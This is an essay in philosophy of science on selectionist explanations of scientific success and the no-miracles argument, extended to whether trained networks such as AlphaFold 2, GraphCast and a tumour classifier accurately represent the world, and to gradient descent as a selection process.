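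Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use this idea to explain when prediction matters. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor built her theory on part of it and then accurately predicted the rest, while Annie Accommodator built hers on all of it. If we know both theories and can work out their Akaike scores, when each scientist saw the data makes no difference. But if we don't know the theories, or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

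Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it does not guard against overfitting. Sometimes there is no risk of overfitting. In an example from Deborah Mayo, someone calculates the average test score of a class from all the students' scores. The hypothesis that this is the average comes entirely from the data, and it could hardly have better support.

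A known fact can support a theory, but a good fit to the data is sometimes no evidence for it. An anti-realist can accept this, because Akaike's score estimates predictive accuracy, not truth. But it means that selectionists can't explain success just by saying that scientists discard theories that fit badly.

### A radical change of environment

Lipton objected that selection gives no reason to expect a theory's success to continue. In 1985, James Robert Brown made a related objection in biological terms. He thought that the theories scientists adopt make correct novel predictions more often than chance would allow. He compared a novel prediction to a radical change of environment, which most species could not survive. If theories regularly survive such changes, he argued, the analogy with Darwinian selection fails.

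Boyce, in *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, points out that the realist could be asking about either a record of success or a rate of success. The record is easy to explain. Today's best theories have all made successful novel predictions, but testing those predictions was part of the selection process, since scientists would have dropped many of these theories if their predictions had failed.

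The rate is the proportion of newly adopted theories that go on to predict new things correctly. Suppose scientists adopt 1,000 theories, and each has a 1 percent chance of passing its first novel test. About ten will pass, and if scientists discard the others, every theory in the textbooks will have a perfect record. Each of the ten may still have only a 1 percent chance of passing the next test. If half of the 1,000 had passed, the textbooks would look equally impressive, but there would be much more to explain.

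Boyce doubts that novel predictions succeed as often as Brown believed, since people remember the eclipse of 1919 and forget theories whose novel predictions failed. This is a fair warning, but Boyce doesn't count the failures. He also suggests that people may be too confident about untested predictions, because failed predictions from established theories have more than once led to discoveries. Still, engineers risk lives on how physical theories will apply to bridges and aircraft that nobody has built yet, and they seem to have good reason to.

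### Do survivors go on surviving?

Wray answers Lipton by drawing on the comparison with biology. He says we are not surprised when a species that has survived until now survives a while longer, unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive. We should be no more surprised, he argues, when a theory that has predicted well continues to do so.

The biologically informed critics who criticized Psillos's use of red hair also reject this. About 99 percent of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and a species can also disappear by evolving into something else. By one estimate, natural selection could turn a mouse into an animal the size of a cat in 20,000 years. That is too slow for a biologist in the field to notice and too fast for the fossil record, which cannot separate dates less than about 100,000 years apart. Species therefore look more permanent than they are. Over the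 long periods in which natural selection produces its results, it is surprising when a species survives. The critics add that setting aside new competitors doesn't make Wray's claim true, because every newly evolved species is a new competitor.

The argument about timescales is less damaging than it looks, because someone who relies on a theory usually needs it to work next year, and nearly all species survive a year. Wray's exception for changed environments causes him more trouble, because Brown was asking about changed environments. Even when nothing changes, running away will save the mouse tomorrow only if cats keep hunting as they do today, and natural selection cannot ensure that. We can reasonably expect the mouse to survive the week, but only because we already expect the world to stay much the same.

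Even if success is relative to the available rivals, as Wray holds, doing better than them on the old tests doesn't ensure that a theory will do better on new ones. The curve did better than the line on all the student's readings taken together, but with a sixth weight its prediction is off by 9 millimetres, while the line's is off by less than one.

Wray also faces van der Merwe's objection that the physical world, not scientists' interests, ultimately determines which theories survive. Van der Merwe compares science to a court of law, which may consider an eyewitness's report but must accept DNA or fingerprint evidence. Scientists must likewise accept test results, and their preference for simple theories matters only when competing theories do equally well on the tests.

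Wray's main example is the theory that swirling vortices of matter carry the planets around the sun. He thinks Newton looked for a different kind of theory because his research interests differed from those of his predecessors. Van der Merwe, following Psillos, replies that scientists gave up the vortex theory because it conflicted with the observed motions of the planets. No comparable conflict with observation prevented John Cage's *4′33″*, about four and a half minutes of silence, from becoming a classic of modern music.

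Polynesian canoes were subject to both kinds of selection. Functional features affected whether a canoe survived at sea, whereas only other people judged its decoration. Rogers and Ehrlich found in 2008 that the functional features had changed more slowly than the decorative ones, as van der Merwe would expect.

All this makes it plausible that scientific theories survive or fail mainly because of how well they fit the physical world, not because of taste. But experiments have eliminated only theories that somebody tested. To draw any conclusion about next year's experiments, van der Merwe has to assume that their results will follow the regularities scientists have already found.

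### False theories that predicted well

Wray's other answer is that truth cannot be the only source of novel success, because false theories have also made successful novel predictions. Phlogiston theory, for example, held that things give off a substance called phlogiston when they burn, and that a metal loses its phlogiston when it turns into a powdery "calx". Joseph Priestley thought hydrogen was extremely rich in phlogiston, so he predicted that it would turn a calx back into metal, and it did. Chemists now say that the calx is a compound of metal and oxygen, and that the hydrogen removes the oxygen.

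Caloric was supposedly a fluid that makes things hot. Its proponents reasoned that the particles of a gas are too far apart to attract one another noticeably, so only caloric affects how the gas expands. John Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac predicted from this that all gases expand equally when heated by the same amount, which is very nearly right.

Lyons (2003), in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory*, lists thirteen theories that made successful novel predictions but cannot be true according to current science. They include Newtonian mechanics, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom and the original big bang theory. Realists usually reply that a true part of each theory produced its successful predictions, much as Musgrave said of Ptolemy. Whether this reply works has to be settled separately for each theory.

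These cases help Wray less than he might hope. They do not count against realism if realists can find a true part in each theory. If realists cannot, the cases do count against realism, but for reasons that have nothing to do with Darwinian selection, as the biological critics point out. Discarding failed theories also does not explain how Priestley came to be right about hydrogen.

### Being right about what nobody has checked

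Boyce suggests that the selection process might favour empirically adequate theories. He imagines a club that admits only the rich. It would contain an unusually large number of people who have won huge lottery jackpots, although being rich does not explain how any of them won. Similarly, a bias towards empirical adequacy could explain why scientists so often adopt theories that go on to make correct novel predictions. It could do so even if realists are right that empirical adequacy doesn't properly explain why a given theory succeeds.

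Empirical adequacy covers cases nobody has checked yet, so Lyons concludes that it leads to successful novel predictions at least as reliably as truth does. He argues that truth guarantees less than realists suppose, because a theory makes predictions only when combined with further assumptions. Even if Newton's laws were exactly true, an astronomer who used them without knowing about Neptune would predict the wrong path for Uranus.

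It is hard to see how scientists could favour empirically adequate theories. A club can ask applicants for their bank statements, but scientists can establish only that a theory has passed the tests so far. Those tests favour empirically adequate theories over theories that have already failed a test, but not over theories that have passed every test so far and will fail a later one. Boyce also mentions Laudan's idea that scientific tests are so rigorous that we can safely project their results onto future cases. This is sensible, but it relies on inductive inference, which Shech pressed Wray on.

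The history of science makes the strict form of this suggestion harder to defend. Park argues in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism* that if anti-realists take the failures of past theories to show that current theories are probably false, they must also accept that current theories are probably not empirically adequate, because the old theories were wrong about observable things too. A selectionist would do better to claim a bias towards theories that are nearly right over a wide range of cases. Newtonian mechanics, for example, was never empirically adequate, but it has been accurate enough to guide spacecraft.

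In *An Antirealist Explanation of the Success of Science*, the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford (2000) offers a property that suits such theories better. He explains a theory's success by its predictive similarity to the true theory of the same domain, meaning roughly that the two make nearly the same predictions. On this view, Ptolemy's astronomy worked because it put the planets in nearly the same places in the sky as the correct astronomy does. Unlike the example of the mouse and the cat, this explains why a particular theory succeeds, and it doesn't require that theory to be true. Stanford argues that truth is no more plausible an explanation, even when the success is a novel prediction.

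Psillos (2001), in *Predictive Similarity and the Success of Science*, doubts that an explanation that mentions the true theory is really anti-realist, and argues that it is unsatisfactory in any case. The first doubt seems answerable, because an anti-realist can believe there is a true theory of the planets without believing that anybody has found it.

A more serious problem is that two theories may make similar predictions in some cases and not in others. The student's curve closely matches the real law of the spring for one to five weights, but not for six or seven. The similarity explains novel success only when it extends to untested cases, and we need some reason to believe that it does. The realist needs the same kind of reason, because even a theory that scientists believe to be true has been tested in only finitely many cases.

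Park shares Leplin's complaint that selectionists reverse cause and effect. The complaint is right about the predictions that led scientists to select a theory. The theory's survival does come before the success of its later predictions, but it doesn't make them come true.

Park also thinks realists can explain why a successful theory eventually loses by saying that a rival came closer to the truth. Wray doubts that greater success is a sign of being closer to the truth. Park replies that if a hundred people in Los Angeles each take a step towards the White House, they all get closer even though none of them arrives. The comparison works because everybody knows where the White House is. With theories, scientists can observe only that the predictions are improving, and the two sides disagree about whether this shows that theories are getting closer to the truth about unobservable things.

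### What the filter cannot supply

Maher's coin flips can show how much selection contributes by itself. A hundred flips have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If a different person bets on each one, every flip eliminates half of the people who are left, so two remain after 99 flips. Both have predicted every flip correctly, but one is betting on heads next and the other on tails, so 99 rounds of strict selection give us no information about the hundredth flip. The same is true of the spring, because whatever length one picks for the sixth weight, some slightly more flexible curve passes through all five readings and that length.

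Suppose instead that only four people enter. One always bets on heads, one always bets on tails, and the other two alternate, one starting with heads and the other with tails. If one of them is still in after 99 flips, following that person's next bet would be very reasonable. A perfect record in this contest would be astonishing unless the coin followed a pattern, whereas somebody in the larger contest was bound to have one. Both contests eliminate people by the same rule, so the difference comes entirely from the candidate pool.

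To explain success on untested cases, a selectionist therefore needs more than the discarding of failures. One could add the assumption that the regularities in tested cases also hold in untested ones. Wray may be right that he doesn't need to explain why induction works, but he does need to assume that it does. Alternatively, one could add a bias in which theories get proposed. Scientists might mostly propose theories that, if they fit the known cases, will also fit new ones, as the student would if she only ever thought of straight lines. Such a bias explains why scientists' methods keep working, but anyone relying on it in a new case still has to assume that the pattern won't stop at the ninety-ninth flip.

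Anti-realists can accept both additions without believing in electrons. But they still have to explain why physicists so often propose formulas that keep working, out of all the formulas that would fit what they know. Perhaps earlier failures taught physicists which kinds of formula to try, but those lessons help with a new problem only if it resembles the old ones.

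## Does the no-miracles argument apply to trained networks?

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, and their order largely determines how the chain folds. Every two years, in a contest called CASP, research groups predict structures that laboratories have worked out by experiment but not yet published. At the fourteenth contest, AlphaFold 2's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

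A physicist who proposes a formula can usually say why she chose it. AlphaFold 2's parameters came from training rather than from anyone's choice, and nobody can yet translate them into principles that a biologist could state. But we can still ask, as Putnam did of scientific theories, whether the system could do so well if nothing inside it were accurate.

In 2024 the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argued that anyone who accepts Putnam's no-miracles argument for theories should accept a version of it for systems like AlphaFold 2. They don't say that either argument is sound. They point out that an anti-realist could use the comparison to argue that Putnam's reasoning may be flawed, since it would also commit us to accurate representations inside opaque networks.

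### The base rate

Colin Howson, as well as P.D. Magnus and Craig Callender, objected that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy when applied to a single theory. Suppose that 90 percent of approximately true theories succeed and 10 percent of all others do. If 10 theories out of 1,000 are approximately true, about 9 of those succeed, but so do about 99 of the other 990, so a successful theory has only about an 8 percent chance of being approximately true. If 500 were approximately true, the chance would be 90 percent. A realist who assumes that many theories are approximately true has assumed most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

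Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel therefore use a version that Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann developed, which starts from a whole field of theories. Scientists can count how often theories in the field succeed, much as one can toss a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Suppose 30 percent succeed. If none of the theories were approximately true, we would expect 10 percent to succeed, and if all of them were, 90 percent. The observed figure is a quarter of the way from 10 to 90, so about a quarter of the theories are approximately true. Write $S$ for success and $T$ for approximate truth, and take every probability as conditional on the observed frequency:

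$$P(T) = \frac{P(S) - P(S \mid \neg T)}{P(S \mid T) - P(S \mid \neg T)} = \frac{0.3 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.25$$

$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(S)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.3} = 0.75$$

In a field of 1,000 theories, 250 are approximately true and 225 of those succeed. Of the other 750, 75 succeed. So 225 of the 300 successful theories are approximately true, even though most theories in the field fail, and reaching this result doesn't require assuming a base rate.

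The result is very sensitive to how often theories far from the truth succeed. The table varies that figure and keeps the other two at 0.9 and 0.3.

| Success rate of theories far from the truth | Share of all theories that are approximately true | Share of successful theories that are approximately true |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 33% | 98% |
| 5% | 29% | 88% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 14% | 43% |
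| 25% | 8% | 23% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

Once more than 18 percent of false theories succeed, a successful theory is more likely than not to be far from the truth. But nobody can measure that rate without knowing which theories are false. Scientists would observe the same 30 percent success rate if a quarter of the theories were approximately true, or if none were and 30 percent of them worked anyway. Realists still think it would be miraculous for so many false theories to work, and anti-realists still disagree. Dawid and Hartmann repaired the logic of the argument, but they gave anti-realists no new reason to accept the premise that false theories rarely succeed.

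The count also has to include the failures. Suppose engineers discard their bad networks, and someone who looks only at the published ones finds that 80 percent succeed. Using 0.8 instead of 0.3 in the formula would give the result that 98 percent of the successful networks are accurate. That calculation is mistaken because the one-in-ten figure was for all the candidates, while the 80 percent figure leaves out most of the failures.

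### Accuracy in place of truth

A network contains numbers, and numbers are neither true nor false. Hooker and Hooker thought this counted against realism, since a network predicts well even though training fixes the states of its internal nodes numerically and not logically. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel reply that being true is only one way to represent something faithfully. A map isn't a sentence, but it can show, accurately or inaccurately, that the Nile is 4,100 miles long. Many philosophers, including van Fraassen, think of theories themselves as families of models, which people normally call accurate or inaccurate, not true or false. For networks, the three therefore replace approximate truth with accurate representation.

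Whether a network can represent anything at all is more controversial. Ronald Giere argued that a model can't represent a thing just by resembling it. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, and a woman resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, though she doesn't represent it. He thought somebody has to intend the model to stand for the thing in particular respects. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel answer that the model only has to be *about* the thing, which doesn't require anyone's intentions. The leading naturalistic theories of mind use the causes, structure or function of brain states to explain how they come to be about things, and such an explanation could apply to a network too. No single node in AlphaFold 2 stands for anything, but the same is plausibly true of single neurons.

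A network also contains nothing that looks like a theory. On this point, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel appeal to the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet should be, and astronomers found it close to that position. He used Newton's law of gravitation, along with estimates of the planets' masses, a model that treated planets as points, and an assumption that the new planet moved in the plane of the earth's orbit. He also used the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb that put the planet about twice as far from the sun as Uranus. The rule works for some planets but is far from true in general. The three philosophers conclude that a success like this is evidence for the accuracy of the apparatus as a whole, and that a network is an apparatus of the same sort.

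This answer raises a problem for anyone interested in learned concepts. Le Verrier's method was accurate enough to find a planet even though it included a false rule. A network could likewise be accurate overall while one of its internal features corresponded to nothing.

AlphaFold 2's first stage compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, draws on known structures, and produces two tables of numbers. One holds information about the related sequences, the other about the likely arrangement of the folded chain. The second stage turns the tables into a three-dimensional structure and refines it repeatedly. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel think the tables represent features of the protein, partly because a human scientist could use them to narrow down the possible structures. They add that AlphaFold 2 would be unlikely to succeed if it systematically misrepresented proteins.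 For example, if its tables put point A close to B and B close to C, but A very far from C, no physical object could have those distances.

That is convincing about gross errors in the tables, but it may be circular in the way Musgrave complained about. If "accurately represents protein structure" only means that the system outputs the right structures, it just restates the success it should explain. The claim is informative only if it covers the intermediate steps, which the three philosophers admit are opaque. They find it reasonable to think that AlphaFold 2 uses many statistical laws about how the parts of proteins fit together, but nobody can say what those laws are.

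DeepMind's engineers did build some knowledge of proteins into the system, including the fact that related proteins fold in similar ways and the geometry that rules out the impossible distances above. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that such choices matter. With an off-the-shelf network, scientists can only calculate an answer and believe it, because they have no accepted way of matching parts of the network to parts of the world. Such a network may predict very well, but Kieval would not call it a scientific representation, by which he means something people can reason with. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel require less than this. If engineers base the architecture on a theory of the subject, Kieval thinks they have some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that the trained network tracks general structure.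 One explanation is that a good choice of architecture removes from the candidate pool some networks that would have succeeded without being accurate.

### A system with no past

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel want to know why the finished AlphaFold 2 system predicts well. They argue that its history can't be the explanation, because it would predict well even if it had popped into existence fully formed on DeepMind's servers. In their view, pointing to its training on the Protein Data Bank, a large collection of structures that scientists have already solved, answers a different question, and they cite Leplin's example of the Wimbledon finalists.

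A network's parameters explain its success because the same parameters would carry out the same calculation wherever they came from. But the no-miracles argument is also an inference from success to accuracy, and for that purpose the history matters a good deal. A system that had simply memorised the whole Protein Data Bank would perform equally well on those proteins whether it had been trained or had appeared from nowhere. Its current state would explain its success, but the explanation would be a long list of answers. Nobody can yet read AlphaFold 2's parameters well enough to rule out such memorisation by inspection, so knowing which proteins were in its training data is some of the best evidence about what sort of explanation to expect.

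Similarly, how the company chose Clara didn't explain how she got the number right, but it was a very good reason not to think she was psychic.

### Quasi-representations and the weather

In the abstract of a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom announced two doubts of his own about whether the AI argument was as plausible as the traditional one, and offered a new argument in response. *Explaining AI's successes* (Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel 2026) defends that new argument, which concludes only that a successful network contains *quasi-representations*, things that would count as representations if they were about something. For example, if the cracks in a dry lake bed happened to match the street plan of Paris, a tourist could use a photograph of them to find her way to the Louvre, even though the cracks are not about Paris.

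The new conclusion is weaker, so it is easier to support. A critic can agree that a network contains something that matches the weather while thinking that nothing can be about the weather unless somebody intends it to be.

Their example is GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on records of past weather. According to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), GraphCast beat the best operational forecasting system on 90 percent of 1,380 targets in 2023 and produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. A quasi-representation in GraphCast might be a group of numbers midway through the calculation that rise and fall with a storm's strength and affect the forecast as a storm should.

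Researchers have begun to look for quasi-representations in AI weather models. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied tools designed for language models to GraphCast's intermediate layers and reported interpretable physical features. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig (2026) found that GraphCast and a similar model called Aurora first make changes on large spatial scales and then move to smaller ones. The features are better evidence for quasi-representations than the order of the scales is, because working from coarse to fine could be an efficient way to calculate almost anything.

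Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against the charge of triviality, but it is not clear how much is left for realists and anti-realists to disagree about. Pizzochero and Ratti treat a quasi-representation as close to a compressed description of regularities in the data. If that is right, van Fraassen could accept the conclusion without changing his mind, since he already held that successful theories latch on to actual regularities. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel consider their argument's compatibility with anti-realism an advantage. It is, if the aim is to find out what networks contain, but it also means that the argument can't settle the dispute Putnam was engaged in.

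### The argument applied twice

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a much stronger conclusion. They observe that a trained network plays the role of a theory, because it condenses a mass of data and then makes predictions about new data. Networks do this extraordinarily well at tasks such as recognising images, playing Go and writing code. They argue that this success would be miraculous if a network's representations and computations did not at least roughly correspond to entities and laws in the training data, "and thus in the natural world". They conclude that the network's representations refer to real things and that the theories implicit in the network are a useful guide to the true structure of the task.

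The argument depends on the step from the training data to the natural world. If slides with metastases were dyed more deeply, a network that relied on the dye would correspond to a regularity in the data, but it would be a poor guide to cancer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state their argument without counting how often networks succeed. They refer readers to Dawid and Hartmann for a formal version, but that version requires both a frequency of success and a low success rate for networks whose representations are wrong.

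Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations of networks. Suppose a researcher proposes a step-by-step account of how a network reaches its answers. If the account correctly predicts the activity in every layer, and the activity behaves as representations should when she intervenes on it, then it would be a remarkable coincidence if the account were badly wrong. They cite an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the kind of adding we do on a clock face) as one that meets both conditions.

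This second use of the argument is stronger, mainly because it relies so little on the claim that success would otherwise be a miracle. A researcher can read every number in a network exactly, change any of them and run the calculation again, which no physicist can do with the inside of the sun. But a correct account of a network isn't evidence that the network represents the world correctly. For example, a researcher might show beyond reasonable doubt that a network detects metastases by the intensity of the dye rather than by features of the tumor.

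### Are a network's successes predictions?

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel rely on novel predictions, the successes that are hardest to dismiss. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that networks hardly make any. In the philosophers' sense, a theory predicts only what it was not built to fit, whereas engineers call every output of a network a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti adapt the philosophers' sense to networks by counting a correct output as an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input, and as a prediction otherwise.

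On that definition, a correct answer about an image the network has never seen looks like a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti disagree because they think training selects a network for its response to patterns, not to individual images. They take the idea of a *real pattern* from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a pattern as real if it lets you describe the data more briefly than by listing every piece of it. You can always describe a picture made of 900 black or white dots with 900 digits, but if it shows five evenly spaced black bars, a much shorter description is enough. A random scatter of dots has no shorter description. A trained network likewise takes much less space to write down than a list of every possible image with its label, so Pizzochero and Ratti see training as a search for real patterns.

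They apply this to their tumour classifier, which scored 0.98 on held-out slides from the hospital that supplied its training images and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital. The training images contained some patterns specific to how the first hospital prepares slides, and some that distinguish metastatic from healthy tissue at both hospitals. Ideally, a held-out slide from the first hospital contains only patterns on which training selected the network. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore count a correct answer about it as a pure accommodation, even though the slide is new. A slide from the second hospital contains the shared patterns and some unfamiliar ones, so a correct answer is a mixture of accommodation and prediction. A pure prediction would need an input with no familiar patterns, and a correct answer about such an input would be luck.

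They then pose a dilemma for the realist. If success means making novel predictions in the strict sense, networks almost never succeed, and an accurate network would not be likely to succeed. If success includes correct answers about unfamiliar slides, most successes are accommodations, which are not miracles because the selection of the model explains them.

This might seem to turn physics into accommodation as well, because general relativity's prediction about starlight depended on facts about gravity that already showed up in the data Einstein had. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that Einstein was also guided by principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, while the constraints on a network are generic. The constraints on their classifier are generic, but those on AlphaFold 2 are less so, because its engineers built in facts about evolution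 and geometry. By Pizzochero and Ratti's standard, some of AlphaFold 2's success should therefore count as prediction.

### Distance from the training data

Nobody can inspect an image and count the patterns it shares with thousands of others, so Pizzochero and Ratti measured something else. They took the classifier's list of 512 numbers for each image $x$, rescaled it to a standard length and called it $z(x)$. They then found the $k$ training images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(k)}$ whose lists were closest to it, and defined a prediction score as the average distance to them:

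$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z(x) - z(x^{(j)}) \rVert$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. With $k = 1$, an image that matches a training image scores 0, and one that has nothing in common with any training image scores 1.

With $k = 10$, the median score for images from the second hospital was 0.11 when the classifier was right and 0.19 when it was wrong. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. The classifier was also less confident about high-scoring images, even when it was right. The rank correlation between score and confidence among correct answers was −0.85 with $k = 100$, where −1 would mean that confidence always fell as the score rose. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most of the successes are largely accommodations, and that networks tend to fail in the cases that would come closest to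 real predictions.

They repeated the measurement on ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter model that Meta trained on protein sequences from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins added to a curated database in 2026, hid 15 percent of the amino acids in each, and had ESM-2 predict them. Among its 5,583 correct answers, the median score was 0.17 with $k = 10$, and the highest was 0.43. They compared the new proteins with a sample of 10,000 older sequences because the full training set was too large. A larger sample could only have lowered the scores. They acknowledge that most proteins new to a database are related to old ones.

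These results are less damaging to the realist than they look, because the score measures distance in the network's internal numbers. Two slides can look very different and still get similar numbers if the network ignores the difference. A classifier that had learned to ignore the stain and respond only to the disease would put metastases from both hospitals in the same place and get very low scores, and a realist would welcome that result. The actual scores for correct answers were almost the same for the second hospital's slides as for held-out slides from the first (a median of 0.19 against 0.18 with $k = 1000$). Pizzochero and Ratti read this as a sign of accommodation, but it could equally be a sign that the network has learned what the two hospitals' slides have in common.

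The link between score and confidence isn't very surprising either, because the classifier calculates its confidence from the same 512 numbers. An image that lands in the gap between the metastatic and the healthty training images is far from both, so it gets a high score, and the classifier should also have low confidence about it. For ESM-2, Pizzochero and Ratti averaged the model's internal numbers over the whole protein, so every hidden amino acid in a protein gets the same score. It would help to know how scrambled sequences score. If they also scored near 0.17, we could learn little from that figure about how familiar the real proteins were.

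### What selection leaves to explain

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel ask why a finished network works, and Pizzochero and Ratti answer that engineers selected it for the patterns it uses. This looks like another case of the missing-explanation objection. But Pizzochero and Ratti also point out that, because of quirks like the dye, success on the first hospital's held-out slides is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about tissue. This is true whether or not selection explains the success.

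The frequency argument can accommodate this point. In the earlier example, a quarter of the candidate networks rely on the tissue and the rest on the dye. Suppose that 90 percent of the tissue networks pass any test we set. If 80 percent of the dye networks pass on held-out slides, a network that passes has only a 27 percent chance of relying on the tissue, barely more than before the test. If only 10 percent of the dye networks pass at the second hospital, a network that passes there has a 75 percent chance. The figures are invented, but the difference between the two results comes from how often the networks that rely on the wrong thing pass each test, and we can compare those rates without deciding whether the second hospital's slides are predictions or accommodations.

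The dilemma is weaker than it first appears, because a realist can base the argument on success under a distribution shift, even if Pizzochero and Ratti call this accommodation. They say that such success should raise our confidence that a network has captured the intended patterns, and that this, not prediction as such, confirms a network. Their criticism still works against anyone who treats success on unseen data as enough.

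Pizzochero and Ratti may also have conceded more than they meant to. They explain the classifier's success at the second hospital by patterns that both hospitals share. That explanation works only if the classifier's output depends on those patterns and keeps depending on them when the stain changes, which is most of what it takes to track them. Because the classifier's response to shared patterns is part of their explanation, they can't leave open what it responds to, the way van Fraassen could leave open what the mouse thinks about the cat. His explanation required only that the mouse ran.

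This concession does not commit them to saying that the classifier detects metastasis. The shared patterns are whatever the two hospitals' images have in common, which may include crowded nuclei or habits that the pathologists shared when they marked the slides. An anti-realist can accept that the classifier tracks a pattern in the images without claiming anything about cells, which are too small to be observable by van Fraassen's standard.

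The tracking may also be patchy. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that a system understands a property to the extent that its internal model tracks real regularities, stays reliably connected to the thing it models, and supports good predictions. He thinks that many networks meet this standard, but that their understanding is usually "fractured", made up of many pieces that each work locally and often don't match the variables a scientist would use. A classifier with this kind of understanding could do well at both hospitals without any single concept that tracks metastasis.

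Pizzochero and Ratti's explanation also depends on their claim that training selects for patterns rather than for answers to individual images. But the loss is only an average over individual images. Freeborn describes experiments from 2017 in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, which left no pattern to find. The networks still learned the labels perfectly. When networks of the same design were trained on real labels, they also did well on new images. Evidently they could have memorised the real labels but learned something more general. A low loss can't explain why, because memorising would have lowered the loss just as far.

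## Is gradient descent a selection process?

Pizzochero and Ratti describe training as selection, but they never discarded a bad network while training their classifier. They changed one network about 5,000 times. Mice and theories come in large numbers and many of them fail, whereas a single training run contains nothing that obviously corresponds to those failures. Even so, discarding failures and following a gradient are closely related mathematically.

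### Going downhill by mutation

Suppose a network has a single parameter $x$ and its loss is $x^2$. The parameter is at 3, so the loss is 9. Calculus gives a slope of $2x = 6$, and gradient descent therefore lowers $x$. Someone who knew no calculus could make two mutants instead, one at 3.1 and one at 2.9. Their losses are 9.61 and 8.41, so the mutant at 2.9 is better, and keeping it moves $x$ in the same direction as gradient descent. The mutants also reveal how steep the slope is. Their losses differ by 1.20 and they are 0.2 apart, and 1.20 divided by 0.2 is exactly 6. (It is exact because the loss is a parabola. For most losses the answer is approximate, and it improves as the mutants get closer together.)

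With many parameters, one can mutate all of them at once. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, $\sigma$ for the size of the mutations, and $\varepsilon_i$ for a list of random numbers, one per parameter, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training methods known as evolution strategies estimate the gradient from $n$ pairs of opposite mutants:

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i) - L(\theta - \sigma\varepsilon_i)}{2\sigma}\, \varepsilon_i$$

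The formula weights each random direction by how much the loss rises along it. With one parameter, one pair, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it gives 6, as before. With many pairs, it approximates the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the loss, averaged over mutations of size $\sigma$. Researchers at OpenAI used this kind of estimate in 2017 to train networks to play Atari games.

*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) illustrates a similar procedure with a digital creature that has four neurons and three adjustable numbers. Before each trial, its wiring changes slightly at random. If the creature then collects more light than on earlier trials, the procedure shifts the wiring in the direction of that change, without calculating a gradient.

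These methods use mutants to decide how to move the parent. A cruder method is simply to keep a mutant or discard it, which is closer to what van Fraassen had in mind. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, worked out what this does to a single network. Add a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. If the loss does not rise, the mutant replaces its parent, and otherwise the parent stays. When $\sigma$ is very small, each attempt moves the network, on average, straight down the steepest slope by

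$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

Any mutation goes partly along the slope and partly sideways. If the mutation is small, only the part along the slope affects whether the mutant survives. The sideways parts go left as often as right, so they cancel in the average, and only the downhill mutants remain.

Under this rule, unlike in ordinary gradient descent, the length of the average step doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues recover ordinary gradient descent by accepting a worse mutant with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$, where $\Delta L$ is the rise in loss and $\beta$ sets how strict the new rule is. The average step is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\sigma^2 \nabla L(\theta)$, which is gradient descent with a step size of $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\sigma^2$.

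Whitelam and colleagues checked the strict rule on a network with 7,489 parameters that had to reproduce a sine wave. They trained it once by gradient descent and 100 times by mutation, always from the same starting point. Averaging the parameters of the 100 mutated networks gave essentially the network that gradient descent had produced. From this they infer that networks trained in the two ways will also generalize in the same way. The result isn't enough to support that inference, because the average network isn't any of the 100. Individual lineages scatter around it, and when they used the looser rule on a smaller network, single lineages looked very little like the path of gradient descent.

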